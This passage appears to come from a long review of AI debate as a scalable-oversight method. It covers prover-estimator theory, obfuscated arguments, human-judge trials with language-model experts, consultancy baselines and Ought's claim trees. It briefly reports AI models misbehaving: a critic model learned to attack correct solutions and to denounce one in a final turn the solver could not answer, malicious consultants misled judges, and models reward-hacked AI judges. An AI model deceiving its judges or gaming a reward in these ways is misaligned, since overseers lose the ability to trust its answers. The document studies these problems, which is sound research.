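A month later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed giving the two sides different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. The process continues until a human can judge what is left. Alice also scores points along the way if Bob's new estimates conflict with his earlier ones in the direction she predicted.

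Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says that one of these estimates is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 points and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so her average gain is zero. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to find the flaw. Now he doesn't have to, because Alice can expect to gain points only if she knows something about the flaw's location that he doesn't.

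Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that stops her from profiting on average from false answers and needs only moderately more computation than her strategy. An honest Alice with a suitable argument can also secure a minimum reward against any Bob. Therefore, if training finds the equilibrium of this game, Alice will answer almost all questions correctly, though the judge may still get individual debates wrong.

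An honest Alice needs to know the correct answer to every subclaim, and her argument has to be stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing, for some fairly small number ρ. For example, suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most of them do. If two of the eight, chosen at random, turn out to be flawed, only six remain, which is not a majority. Each positive study had a 25% chance of being flawed, but the conclusion was certain to fail, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, one error at a random step is enough to break the proof, so ρ is 100.

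The training needed grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the depth. At depth 3, ρᵈ is 64 for the studies and a million for the proof. Ought's weakest-link rule has the same drawback as the proof.

Bob also needs abilities similar to Alice's. Discussing *Prover-Estimator Debate*, his 2025 summary with Brown-Cohen, Irving said that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob couldn't defend against. The human must also judge the final small claims correctly, and systematic human biases could break the guarantee.

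If Alice knows the right answer but has no stable argument for it, the protocol rejects her answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. She had been asking how a judge could accept honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and rejecting both had always been a safe option. Her objection seems right for long chains of reasoning in which every step must hold. The protocol is more promising for conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence.

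The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they co-authored the July 2026 revision.

### Early tests with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play Alice and Bob on questions about long passages. Training had little effect; in the main run, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% and Alice hardly changed her behaviour. In a sample debate, her subclaims drifted away from the original claim and Bob's estimates stayed near 50%. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the theory and how models learn, not to scale. But they list small models and shallow trees among their limitations, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. They did not test obfuscated arguments and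 do not present the result as a refutation.

Simpler forms of debate have trained models more successfully. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by a Google DeepMind team, reported that debate on mathematics problems made models less likely to please an AI judge with wrong answers. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (July 2026) describes runs in which one model solved mathematics problems and another criticised its solutions. The solutions improved, but the critic learned to attack correct ones in harsh language, and a weak AI judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In one version the critic agreed with a solution and then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. These results come from a single random seed, and the deception was cruder than hiding a flaw in an argument.

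Irving thinks most experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscation. Barnes would like to see well-trained judges engage deeply with each debate and reach the correct answer with very high reliability. She is less interested in whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, because testing that requires so many debates that each has to be cheap and shallow.

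## Controlled trials of debate before one human judge

Academic researchers later ran the kind of controlled trial that OpenAI's team had given up on, comparing judges who read debates with judges who had another form of help. Researchers at New York University (NYU), where Sam Bowman worked on debate, ran several of these trials.

Most of the trials used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mainly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The experts had read the story, but the judge had not. The experimenters kept only the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

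### Two trials in which arguments did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) ran the first trial and reported it in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for whichever answer they were given. Each argument could have at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotes. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger for a wrong answer because wrong answers are harder to defend.

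The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds to look through the story, both sides' quotes and both arguments. In two comparison conditions, they saw only the story and the quotes, or only the story. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that both hurried and careful readers had found tempting. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and quotes, and 71.7% with the story, quotes and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order by accuracy on the other questions.

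The quotes therefore seem to have helped, while the arguments had no clear effect. Of 91 judges surveyed, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them too misleading. Judges were also somewhat more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument or more quotes, which a malicious expert can supply as easily as an honest one.

Parrish and colleagues thought that the problem might be that neither writer had replied to the other. In a second trial, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a counter-argument to each argument, again with quotes. They kept the 16 most accurate of 32 judges from a pilot, gave them up to five minutes for each judgment and let them abstain. One payment scheme made it worth abstaining below about 60% confidence, and a stricter one raised this to 75%. After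 the counter-arguments, the judges answered as follows:

| What judges saw besides the story | Payment scheme | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes | Ordinary | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| Quotes and arguments | Ordinary | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
| Quotes | Stricter | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| Quotes and arguments | Stricter | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

The arguments made no significant difference under either scheme. Poor writing is not an obvious explanation, because two people who graded a sample of the arguments gave them an average of more than 7 out of 10. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate may not suit reading comprehension, though it might still help with highly technical questions.

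The comparison in these trials was demanding, because judges in the quotes-only condition already had the passages that two opposing experts considered most useful. The results suggest that the experts' reasoning added nothing to their quotes, which is a narrower finding than the papers' titles imply.

### Live debates between people

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the NYU group made the debates longer and hid the story from the judges. They recruited 19 people to act as both experts and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debating team, and six were members of the research team. The questions came from the hardest part of QuALITY, which most readers given 45 seconds had answered incorrectly and all readers given unlimited time had answered correctly.

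The two experts wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns. In each turn, an expert could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotes that the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge could also ask questions at that point.

In the baseline, consultancy, the judge questioned a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. This expert had twice as much space per round as each debater, so that a round of consultancy could contain as much argument and evidence as a round of debate.

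Michael and colleagues ranked the judges by a score that rewarded accuracy, honest probabilities and speed. If a judge asked for t further rounds and then gave the correct answer a probability of p, the score was log₂(p) − 0.05t. A judge who stopped at once and gave each answer 50% scored −1. A judge who asked for two more rounds and then put 90% on one answer scored about −0.25 if it was right and −3.4 if it was wrong.

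| Condition | Sessions | Accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, human experts | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy, human expert | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate, GPT-4 as experts | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy, GPT-4 as expert | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human experts, judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04). The 95% Wilson intervals run from about 78% to 89% for debate and from 64% to 82% for consultancy. Only human debate earned an average score above −1. In the other conditions, the average judge would have scored higher by answering 50% at the start, because the penalties for confident mistakes and extra rounds outweighed the gains from correct answers.

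Michael and colleagues also report that debates were 68% as long as consultancies, which matches the number of rounds (2.7 against 4.0). The difference in text length was smaller because debaters used more of their space in each round. Multiplying the averages gives about 3,600 characters for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy. Debates also needed less evidence, with experts quoting an average of 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% in consultancies.

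Michael and colleagues attribute debate's advantage to what an opponent can do. A malicious consultant can leave out the passage that would settle the question, and the judge has to guess that it exists and ask for it. In a debate, the honest expert can quote it. A claim also becomes more credible when the opponent fails to refute it, so the experts don't need to quote evidence for everything.

The judges' mistakes fit this explanation. Judges chose the wrong answer in 25 human consultancies, and in about half of these they had failed to get key evidence from a malicious consultant. They also chose the wrong answer in 24 human debates. In 11 of these the honest expert had missed useful evidence, and in eight the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides. Better experts and more patient judges could prevent many of the debate errors, but a more skilful malicious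 consultant would probably cause more errors in consultancy.

GPT-4 was poor at persuading judges of wrong answers. When it was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time if it argued for the correct one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time. GPT-4's weakness at arguing for wrong answers probably explains why consultancy did as well as debate when GPT-4 was the expert.

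### The dispute over the 2023 result

In an online discussion of the trial, one reader called it in effect a negative result. The error bars were wide, and among the comparisons of the four conditions, the authors reported only one significant difference in accuracy, between debate and consultancy (p = 0.04). If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 25. The reader was not an optimist about debate but had still expected a bigger effect, and suspected that academic incentives had led the authors to call a mediocre result promising.

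Julian Michael, the first author, replied that he considered the result positive. He said the main comparison was between human debate and human consultancy, where the team had expected a clear effect. He acknowledged that they had not corrected for multiple comparisons and wished they had more data, but each debate took a lot of work. He added that the information gap was small, since anyone can read one of the stories in about half an hour, and that a persistent judge can often catch a lone liar. He thought debate should help more when the gap is larger.

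The suspicion about motives is unconvincing, because the same group had published two null results the year before and stated them in the titles. The statistical objection is stronger. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from zero to 21 points, and a strict correction for the six possible comparisons among four conditions would require a p-value below about 0.008.

This correction is unnecessary if the researchers chose the main comparison in advance, but they developed the consultancy baseline only in June 2023, about four months after they started collecting debates. The participants therefore had more practice with human debates than with consultancy, which may have given debate an advantage. The difference remained significant (p = 0.049) when Michael and colleagues adjusted for which judges took part in each condition, but this adjustment does not remove any effect of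 practice.

Another author said that he and Michael had judged 36 human debates between them without a mistake, and guessed that more careful judges could reach at least 90% accuracy. Both men helped to design the experiment, so their record is weak evidence of what typical judges could achieve. On its own, the 2023 trial is modest evidence that debate beats consultancy.

### Language models as the experts

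A larger trial the next year, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), gave stronger evidence. It used QuALITY again and kept the story hidden, but the experts were copies of GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a program selected the one that seemed most likely to persuade a judge. The debates lasted three rounds, and the software marked which quotes were genuine.

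Khan and colleagues recruited 30 human judges and kept the 21 who did best on agreement with other judges and on explaining their decisions. Selecting judges by accuracy would have made the results look better than an overseer could expect, since an overseer would have no answer key to select with. After several weeks of practice, each judge received 47 test questions, and together they made 953 judgments.

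Judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. With only the question and the two answers, they were right 60% of the time, which shows that they could guess some answers without help. People who can read the whole story get 89% of QuALITY's hard questions right, which is close to the result with debate, but Khan and colleagues expected such readers to do better on the clearer questions they had selected.

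Each procedure in the trial had a static version, in which the judge read a finished transcript, and an interactive version, in which the judge could ask questions as the exchange developed. Debate beat consultancy in both, but the result was much clearer in the static version (p = 0.001) than in the interactive one (p = 0.048). In static consultancy, GPT-4 Turbo questioned the consultant and the human judge only read the exchange. Some of debate's clearer advantage in the static version may therefore reflect how well GPT-4 Turbo asked questions.

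Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all the wrong decisions and found much the same causes as in 2023. In debates, the honest expert often chose weak quotes. In consultancies, the judge often failed to get the important quotes from a malicious expert. Debate judges had a fairly good sense of when they might be wrong. When Khan and colleagues discarded static-debate decisions made with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges had answered 94% of those correctly.

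Another researcher complained that the abstract should have made clear how narrow the setting was, with one dataset and experts who had a text the judge could not see. One author agreed to add a caveat. He said the team had first tried debate on tasks without a hidden text, using language models as judges, and could not get it to work.

### Why debate helped in 2023 but not in 2022

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons for their success. The 2022 judges could skim the story and may have learned more from it than from the experts. The 2022 writers never had to defend an argument against more than one reply, while the 2023 judges could always ask for another round, which made false claims risky. The 2023 judges could also ask the experts to clear up anything confusing.

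Khan and colleagues' trial makes the last two reasons look less important. Their static debates had a fixed length and no questions from the judge, yet judges were just as accurate as in the interactive version. Both successful trials hid the story from the judge, so that is the most likely of the three explanations. But both also had more rounds than the 2022 trials, and their judges practised for weeks or months, so the evidence doesn't isolate a single cause.

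The two studies also used different baselines. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments helped judges who already had both sides' quotes. In 2023, Michael and colleagues asked whether two experts were better than one who lied half the time. They had no condition in which judges saw both sides' quotes without the arguments. If such judges would also have been right about 84% of the time, the two sets of results do not conflict, and the benefit of debate on these questions comes mostly from having an opponent who selects evidence. An experimenter could test this by hiding the story and giving some judges only the quotes from finished debates.

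### An abandoned trial with code

After Khan and colleagues' trial, researchers at NYU tried to replace the information gap with a skill gap by asking people who could not program to judge questions about code. Each question showed a short function, an input and two possible outputs. Either two language models each argued for one output, or one model acted as a consultant. The judge could search the web.

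The researchers ran two pilots, each with five judges, 10 debates and 10 consultancies. The first used GPT-4 Turbo on fairly easy questions, and the second used Claude 3 Opus on harder ones. All the judges had worked on Khan and colleagues' trial, so they already knew the procedure.

The models argued badly for wrong answers. One function counted the sentences in a text that began with "I", and the input was "Hello world", so the correct output was 0. A consultant assigned to defend 1 claimed that the function was analysing how sentences begin in some metaphorical sense. In a debate about another function, one model admitted that its own answer was implausible. Claude 3 Opus refused to help whenever its instructions hinted at deception, so the researchers had to remove every request to mislead the judge. On the harder questions, the models defending the correct answer also made too many mistakes.

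The researchers abandoned the project in this form but did not count it as evidence against debate. Judges had also done well in consultancy, so the models had not created the danger that an opponent is supposed to remove. A trial of this kind can show little about whether debate protects against deception if a lone malicious expert can't fool the judge. The 2023 consultancies with GPT-4 have the same limitation.

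### Judges who already have an opinion

People may resist a good argument about health or politics because they often care which answer is right, whereas readers of an obscure science-fiction story have no reason to. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 that specialists had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne bacteria and viruses than surgical masks.

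They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judge said whether a claim was true, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then answered again. The models had relevant sources to cite, and the judges could question them. There were 448 sessions of each kind. (Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with language models as judges.)

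| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Overall, final accuracy was 10 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy (p < 0.01). If the sessions were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 66% to 74% for debate and 55% to 64% for consultancy. The true intervals are somewhat wider because most people judged several claims.

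Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 points for mainstream judges and about 5 for sceptics, and the difference for sceptics was not significant (p = 0.2). Both groups improved by about 7 points after debate, so the gap between them came from consultancy, after which mainstream judges became less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Rahman and colleagues argue that seeing both sides helps people change their minds selectively, whereas a single adviser may reinforce a mistaken belief or talk someone out of a correct one. Among mainstream judges who began with the right answer and met a consultant arguing for the wrong one, only 39.5% still had the right answer at the end.

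Judges were overconfident after both procedures. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. It was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. A judge who always said 50% would score 0.25, only slightly worse than the debate judges.

The newest trial, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), also measured prior beliefs, but gave the experts no hidden text or special sources. Its debates covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. One debate was about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Someone who believes such aircraft never existed will probably choose the second, wrong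 answer. The experts were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each wrote three statements of up to 100 words. The instructions made each expert keep to one general position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have started to agree.

The study had 507 participants in five conditions, and each person judged only one question. In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that was not significant. Carro and colleagues say these results support debate as a way for people to oversee AI systems.

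The comparison is weakened because the debate group happened to start below 50%. If its members had guessed again, their accuracy would also have tended to rise towards 50%. The percentages imply 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups this size, the 9-point difference in final accuracy has a 95% interval of roughly −6 to 24 points.

Two other groups in the study also judged a debate individually before discussing it with people or language models. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all three groups, using sizes inferred from the percentages, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. The combined result makes a real benefit of about 10 points more plausible than the first group's result alone, although the judges were still wrong about two times in five.

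Discussion after the debates made little difference. When Carro and colleagues instead combined several people's separate decisions by majority vote, accuracy after the debate was 62.5%. Giving more weight to confident judges raised it to 65.3%. Ought had hoped for a similar gain from ensembling.

### What a comparison with consultancy measures

Consultancy has been the standard baseline for these trials since 2023, but it is artificial for an expert to argue for the wrong answer exactly half of the time. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which may reward answers that merely sound convincing. The even split also makes the comparison fair, because the judge can't infer that an answer is right just because the expert argues for it.

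*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) points out that consultancy has the same structure as ordinary use, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. However, people would soon stop using a model that was wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats making the model argue for false answers as a weakness of the usual baseline, and compares debate with a version of consultancy that does not require this.

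The choice of baseline can change which method wins. Suppose a consultant is honest in a share q of cases, and the judge is right with probability h when the consultant is honest and m when the consultant is malicious. The judge's overall accuracy is then qh + (1 − q)m. The results of the 2023 and 2025 trials give roughly these values:

| Consultant | Honest (h) | Malicious (m) | Accuracy in debate |
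|---|---|---|---|
| People, in Michael and colleagues' trial | 88% | 60% | 84% |
| GPT-4o, in Rahman and colleagues' trial | 84% | 37% | 70% |

When consultants are honest half the time (q = 0.5), judges are more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both trials. But if the human consultants in the first trial had been honest 90% of the time, accuracy with consultancy would have been about 85%, slightly higher than with debate. The two methods would be equally accurate if consultants were honest about 86% of the time in the first trial and 70% in the second. These figures assume that judges would be equally suspicious at any value of q. Judges who knew that a consultant was usually honest would probably trust it more and catch fewer of its lies.

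For someone worried about deceptive AI systems, consultancy results are more informative when honest and dishonest experts are reported separately than when they are averaged. In Michael and colleagues' trial, adding an honest opponent to a dishonest expert raised the judge's accuracy from 60% to 84%, while adding a dishonest opponent to an honest expert lowered it from 88% to 84%. In Rahman and colleagues' trial, the same changes raised accuracy by about 33 points and lowered it by about 14. Debate is therefore most useful when lies are fairly common or very harmful, and it can make judges less accurate when the expert would have been honest anyway.

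## What each judge was allowed to see

Judges in the 2023 debates between people read about 3,600 characters on average before choosing an answer, while a judge of one step in Ought's claim trees read at most 600. The experiments also differed in whether judges could look at the source text and whether they could ask for more.

| Experiment | What the judge saw | Limits | Could the judge ask questions? |
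|---|---|---|---|
| Ought's 2019 game | One question, two replies to it and the answers to any subquestions | 650 characters | Yes, up to six |
| Ought's claim trees, depth 1 | The root claim, with quotes for and against | 200 characters of quotes and 200 of rebuttal | No |
| Claim trees, root step at depth 2 | The root claim, subclaims and rebuttal quotes | Up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttal | No |
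| Physics debates (Barnes and colleagues) | The whole question and every round, with a decision on the last | 250 characters of argument and 250 of objections per expert per round; ten minutes | No |
| First 2022 trial (Parrish and colleagues) | The story, two arguments and up to six quotes | 500 characters per argument and 250 per quote; 90 seconds | No |
| Second 2022 trial (Parrish and colleagues) | The same, then counter-arguments | Five minutes per judgment | No |
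| 2023 debates (Michael and colleagues) | The whole exchange, but not the story | 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotes | Yes, after each round |
| 2024 debates (Khan and colleagues) | The whole exchange, but not the story | 150 words per argument, 900 in all | Only in the interactive version |
| 2026 debates (Carro and colleagues) | The whole exchange; there was no source text | 100 words per statement, 600 in all | No |

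At about six characters per word, 900 words is roughly 5,400 characters, so most debate judges could read several times as much as Ought's. But Ought's judges did not see an unusually small share of the source. A full film review might have 5,000 characters, so the 400 characters of quotes at depth 1 could cover 8% of it, while the 2023 judges saw an average of 3.5% of a much longer story. Most of what the 2023 judges read was the experts' own argument, which Ought's depth-1 judges did not get.

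### One step or the whole exchange

Ought's main distinction, between judging one step and judging a whole debate, fits most of the trials. However, debate does not require the judge to assess everything. Khan and colleagues point out that the original proposal was stricter than their own experiment, because the judge needed to check only one small part of the argument to settle the whole debate. The physics debates came closer to that, because judges decided only the last round.

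A judge who reads a whole debate can use what she learns about an expert in one part to assess what that expert says in another. Michael and colleagues did not tell their judges to punish lies heavily, but the judges usually turned against an expert they caught in an obvious lie. Sometimes they turned against the honest expert. In one debate, the malicious expert convinced the judge that the honest expert had lied, and in another the honest expert had misread the story. In a claim tree, a judge who spots a dishonest use of a quote can only give that step a low rating and can't warn the judges of the other steps.

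Reading both sides together also helps a judge notice when a phrase changes its meaning, as "the iceberg" did in the physics debates. Such a change should be even harder for isolated judges to catch. Suppose an argument has the form "X is true, and X implies Y", where X is true in one sense but implies Y only in another. The judge who checks whether X is true will naturally read it in the first sense, and the judge who assumes X and checks whether Y follows will read it in the second. Both may answer sensibly, so that every step passes and a false conclusion is accepted under the weakest-link rule.

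Barnes and colleagues expected this difficulty to be general, because a small piece of an argument tends to become ambiguous when it is taken out of context. In their mathematical description, two experts disagree about the result of a computation with 2ⁿ steps and keep halving the dispute, as in the prime-counting debate. Each time, the malicious expert states what the computer's memory contained at the halfway point.

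The method works if the judge can read a full description of the memory. If the memory is too large, the malicious expert can leave the description vague. After a few rounds, many interpretations of the halfway point fit the first half and many fit the second, even if none fits both. The honest expert then can't show which half is wrong. In the theoretical model, cross-examination supplies the missing details, which extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check. Limiting what a judge can read can therefore restrict which questions a procedure can decide, as well as make the judge's work harder.

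Seeing the whole exchange has costs too, because a persuasive expert can steer it away from a weak point, as in the early physics debates. The mistakes in the 2023 debates suggest that ordinary inattention was at least as common a problem as eloquence. The percentages that Michael and colleagues report imply that, of the 24 debates judged wrongly, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest expert in nine. The malicious expert had played on a false intuition in seven, and rhetoric or style had swayed the judge in two. (A debate could have more than one of these faults.)

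Judges can also mistake quantity for quality. In the first 2022 trial, Parrish and colleagues found that ten more words of argument raised an answer's chance of being chosen by about 1.2 percentage points, and each additional quote raised it by 4.2 points. Adding subclaims to a claim tree doesn't raise its score under the weakest-link rule, because each one is another step that can fail.

More text does not always help an honest expert either. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that a language-model judge was as accurate after one turn of debate as after two, despite seeing less of the material. Human judges may differ, but the result is a reason not to assume that longer transcripts make judges more accurate.

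### Quotes that mislead

In one of Ought's claim trees, the root claim was, in simplified form, that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotes, both genuine, described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as "a movie about slumming brats". But other parts of the review suggested that the reviewer was calling immature adults in their twenties "kids" and "brats". One of the activists, for example, was a college graduate.

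Ought used probabilities to express the general problem. Let S be the false claim, q the quote and t the full text of the review. In cases like this, P(S | q) is above 0.6 but P(S | q, t) is below 0.1. A judge who has read only the quote and thinks the claim is probably true has therefore drawn a sensible conclusion from evidence that a malicious expert selected.

The rebuttal writer had 200 characters to correct the impression and could use only the reviewer's words. Quoting the line about the graduate might not be enough, because a short quote may not make clear that the graduate belongs to the group, and one graduate does not show that the others have left school. Ought found that in some cases a quote of about 300 characters would have worked, while in others the necessary context was spread through the whole review.

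Scattered clues are hard to use because one alone may not outweigh the quotes. Suppose the quotes make the claim 80% likely (odds of 4 to 1), and the review contains several independent clues, each three times as likely to appear if the activists are adults as if they are at school. One clue reduces the odds to 4 to 3, or 57%, so a judge who had seen only that clue would still put the claim above a 50% threshold. Two clues reduce the probability to 31% and three to 13%. If only one fits into 200 characters, the judge will probably accept the claim, even though the full review contains ample evidence against it.

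Stepwise judging could make this worse. If the expert had put a subclaim, "the activists are kids", between the quotes and the root claim, the judge of the lower step would see the word "kids" in the quote and approve. The judge of the root step would be told to assume that the activists were kids, and would find it quite likely that they were in high school. Neither would see that "kids" was an insult in the quote but a statement about age in the argument.

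The other experiments gave judges more protection against misleading quotes. In the 2019 game, judges could ask for the next sentence. In the first 2022 trial, they could click on a quote to go to that passage in the story. Michael and colleagues displayed all the quotes in the order in which they appeared in the story, which helped judges see how they fitted together. Khan and colleagues thought the software check on quotes was essential, because without it a malicious expert could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right.

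None of these measures prevents an expert from drawing a false conclusion from a real quote. One question in Parrish and colleagues' second trial asked about the main concern of an alien ship. The correct answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's worry that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and argued that this was typical of bounty hunters, although it is equally typical of anyone else who wants live captives.

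The opposing writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the ship's explanation that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". A rebuttal writer in Ought's experiment could have used the quote, if it fitted, but not the observation about what was missing from the story.

### Would a follow-up question have helped?

A debate judge who asked how old the activists were would probably have avoided the error. The honest expert could have replied that they were adults, quoted the line about the graduate and explained that the graduate was one of them. Under the 2023 debate rules, she could also have quoted up to 750 characters over three turns, enough for several scattered clues.

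But most of that benefit comes from the honest expert's freedom to explain, and she has every reason to explain without being asked. The judge has to suspect that "kids" might not mean children before she can ask about it. In the 2024 trial, asking questions made debate judges no more accurate, which supports this view. Khan and colleagues were surprised, since questions let a judge direct the experts towards whatever she is unsure about.

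Questions should matter more in consultancy, where no opponent will mention the graduate. Michael and colleagues describe consultancies in which careful questioning drew out the evidence, but their judges agreed that this was considerably harder than judging a debate.

A debate judge could still get the question wrong. In about five of the 24 debates that judges got wrong in 2023, the honest expert failed to respond to the other expert. An expert who knows the characters are adults may not realise that "kids" has misled the judge, and may spend her turns on something else. Irony is even harder to convey, because the evidence for it can be the tone of a whole review. The honest expert can say that the reviewer is mocking the characters, but the malicious expert can deny it, and the judge must choose between two descriptions of a text she hasn't read.

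### Judges who saw more than their own step

Many judges rated several steps of the same tree, although the comparison with debate assumes that each saw only one. Ought called this "information contamination", and avoiding it would have required a much larger pool of judges. Depth-2 trees received about 32 ratings each on average, so if nobody could rate two steps of the same tree, each would have required that many people, plus another seven for its depth-1 version. Even with the minimum of four ratings per step, an average depth-2 tree would have required about 17 people. The 2019 game had a similar problem. In its largest reported tree, 22 people shared 195 assignments, or nearly nine each, although many of these must have been replies from the experts.

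Contamination makes a stepwise judge more like a debate judge, with some of the same advantages and risks. A judge who remembers the line about the graduate from an earlier step might reject a claim that an isolated judge would accept, but might also be more willing to approve a fourth step after approving three. It is unclear whether contamination made Ought's results look better or worse.

Debate trials need to keep whole cases apart, which is easier than separating the steps of one argument. Michael and colleagues let each person judge only one question about any story, and Khan and colleagues used each story only once in their human trial. Carro and colleagues went furthest by giving each participant only one debate. A live debate can also leak information through timing. Malicious experts often took longer to write, so in 2023 the judge saw neither expert's statement until both were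 ready.

Ought's reading limits were also unequal. A judge of the root step at depth 2 could read up to 600 characters, compared with 400 for a judge at depth 1. The real difference was smaller because some of the extra characters were boilerplate. Depth 2 still had an advantage, so its failure to do clearly better than depth 1 is a little more discouraging.

The evidence available to the group as a whole was probably more unequal. An average depth-2 tree had about three subclaims. If each had the same quote allowance as a depth-1 claim, the judges of one tree saw over 600 characters of supporting quotes between them, instead of 200. Even a clear improvement at depth 2 might then have come from the extra evidence rather than from dividing the argument. On the same assumption, an entire tree would have contained at most about 1,900 characters, roughly half the length of an average debate in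 2023, and one person could have read it in a couple of minutes.

### Missing text and missing skill

Limiting how much a judge can read creates an information gap between the judge and the expert, which the experimenter can widen or narrow at will. If Ought had raised its limit from 400 characters to 5,000, the judge could have read the whole film review and known as much about it as the expert did.

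Such an adjustment would not have closed the skill gap in the physics debates, where the judges already had the whole question. Barnes and colleagues chose physics partly because they thought debate had to be able to handle concepts unfamiliar to the judge.

Short texts cause more trouble when there is a skill gap. A judge of a film review already knows what "the ending" means, but a physics judge may need to learn that "the displacement due to the iceberg" could mean either the volume of ice below the waterline or the volume of water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. An expert with 250 characters, about 40 words, has little room to both teach that distinction and use it in an argument. A judge who reads several rounds can learn a concept once and apply it later, but each isolated judge would have to learn it from the text of a single step.

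Debates without a source text also have less evidence that can be easily checked. Software can check whether a quote from a story is genuine. Khan and colleagues suggest that experimental data might serve the same purpose in debates about physics, and simulators in debates about mathematics. But a judge who does not understand the concepts may still be unable to tell what a correct measurement proves.

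The boundary between the two gaps is not always clear. Working out that "brats" refers to adults takes some reading skill, and a good explanation can teach a layperson a little physics. The 2026 trial is also hard to classify. Carro and colleagues say its topics require expertise, yet one of their questions asks whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight, which anyone could look up.

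Ought eventually wanted untrained judges to check parts of complex arguments by specialists in fields the judges knew nothing about. Its human experiments had not reached that stage. They tested whether people could manage without reading most of a text that they could easily have understood.

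## Tree size, time limits and human-hours

Each of Ought's judges read much less than a debate judge did, but a claim tree needs a judgment for every step. Suppose a root claim rests on three subclaims, each of those on three more, and so on down to quotes at the fifth level. The whole tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 nodes, while a path from the root to a single quote has six nodes.

### Whole trees and single paths

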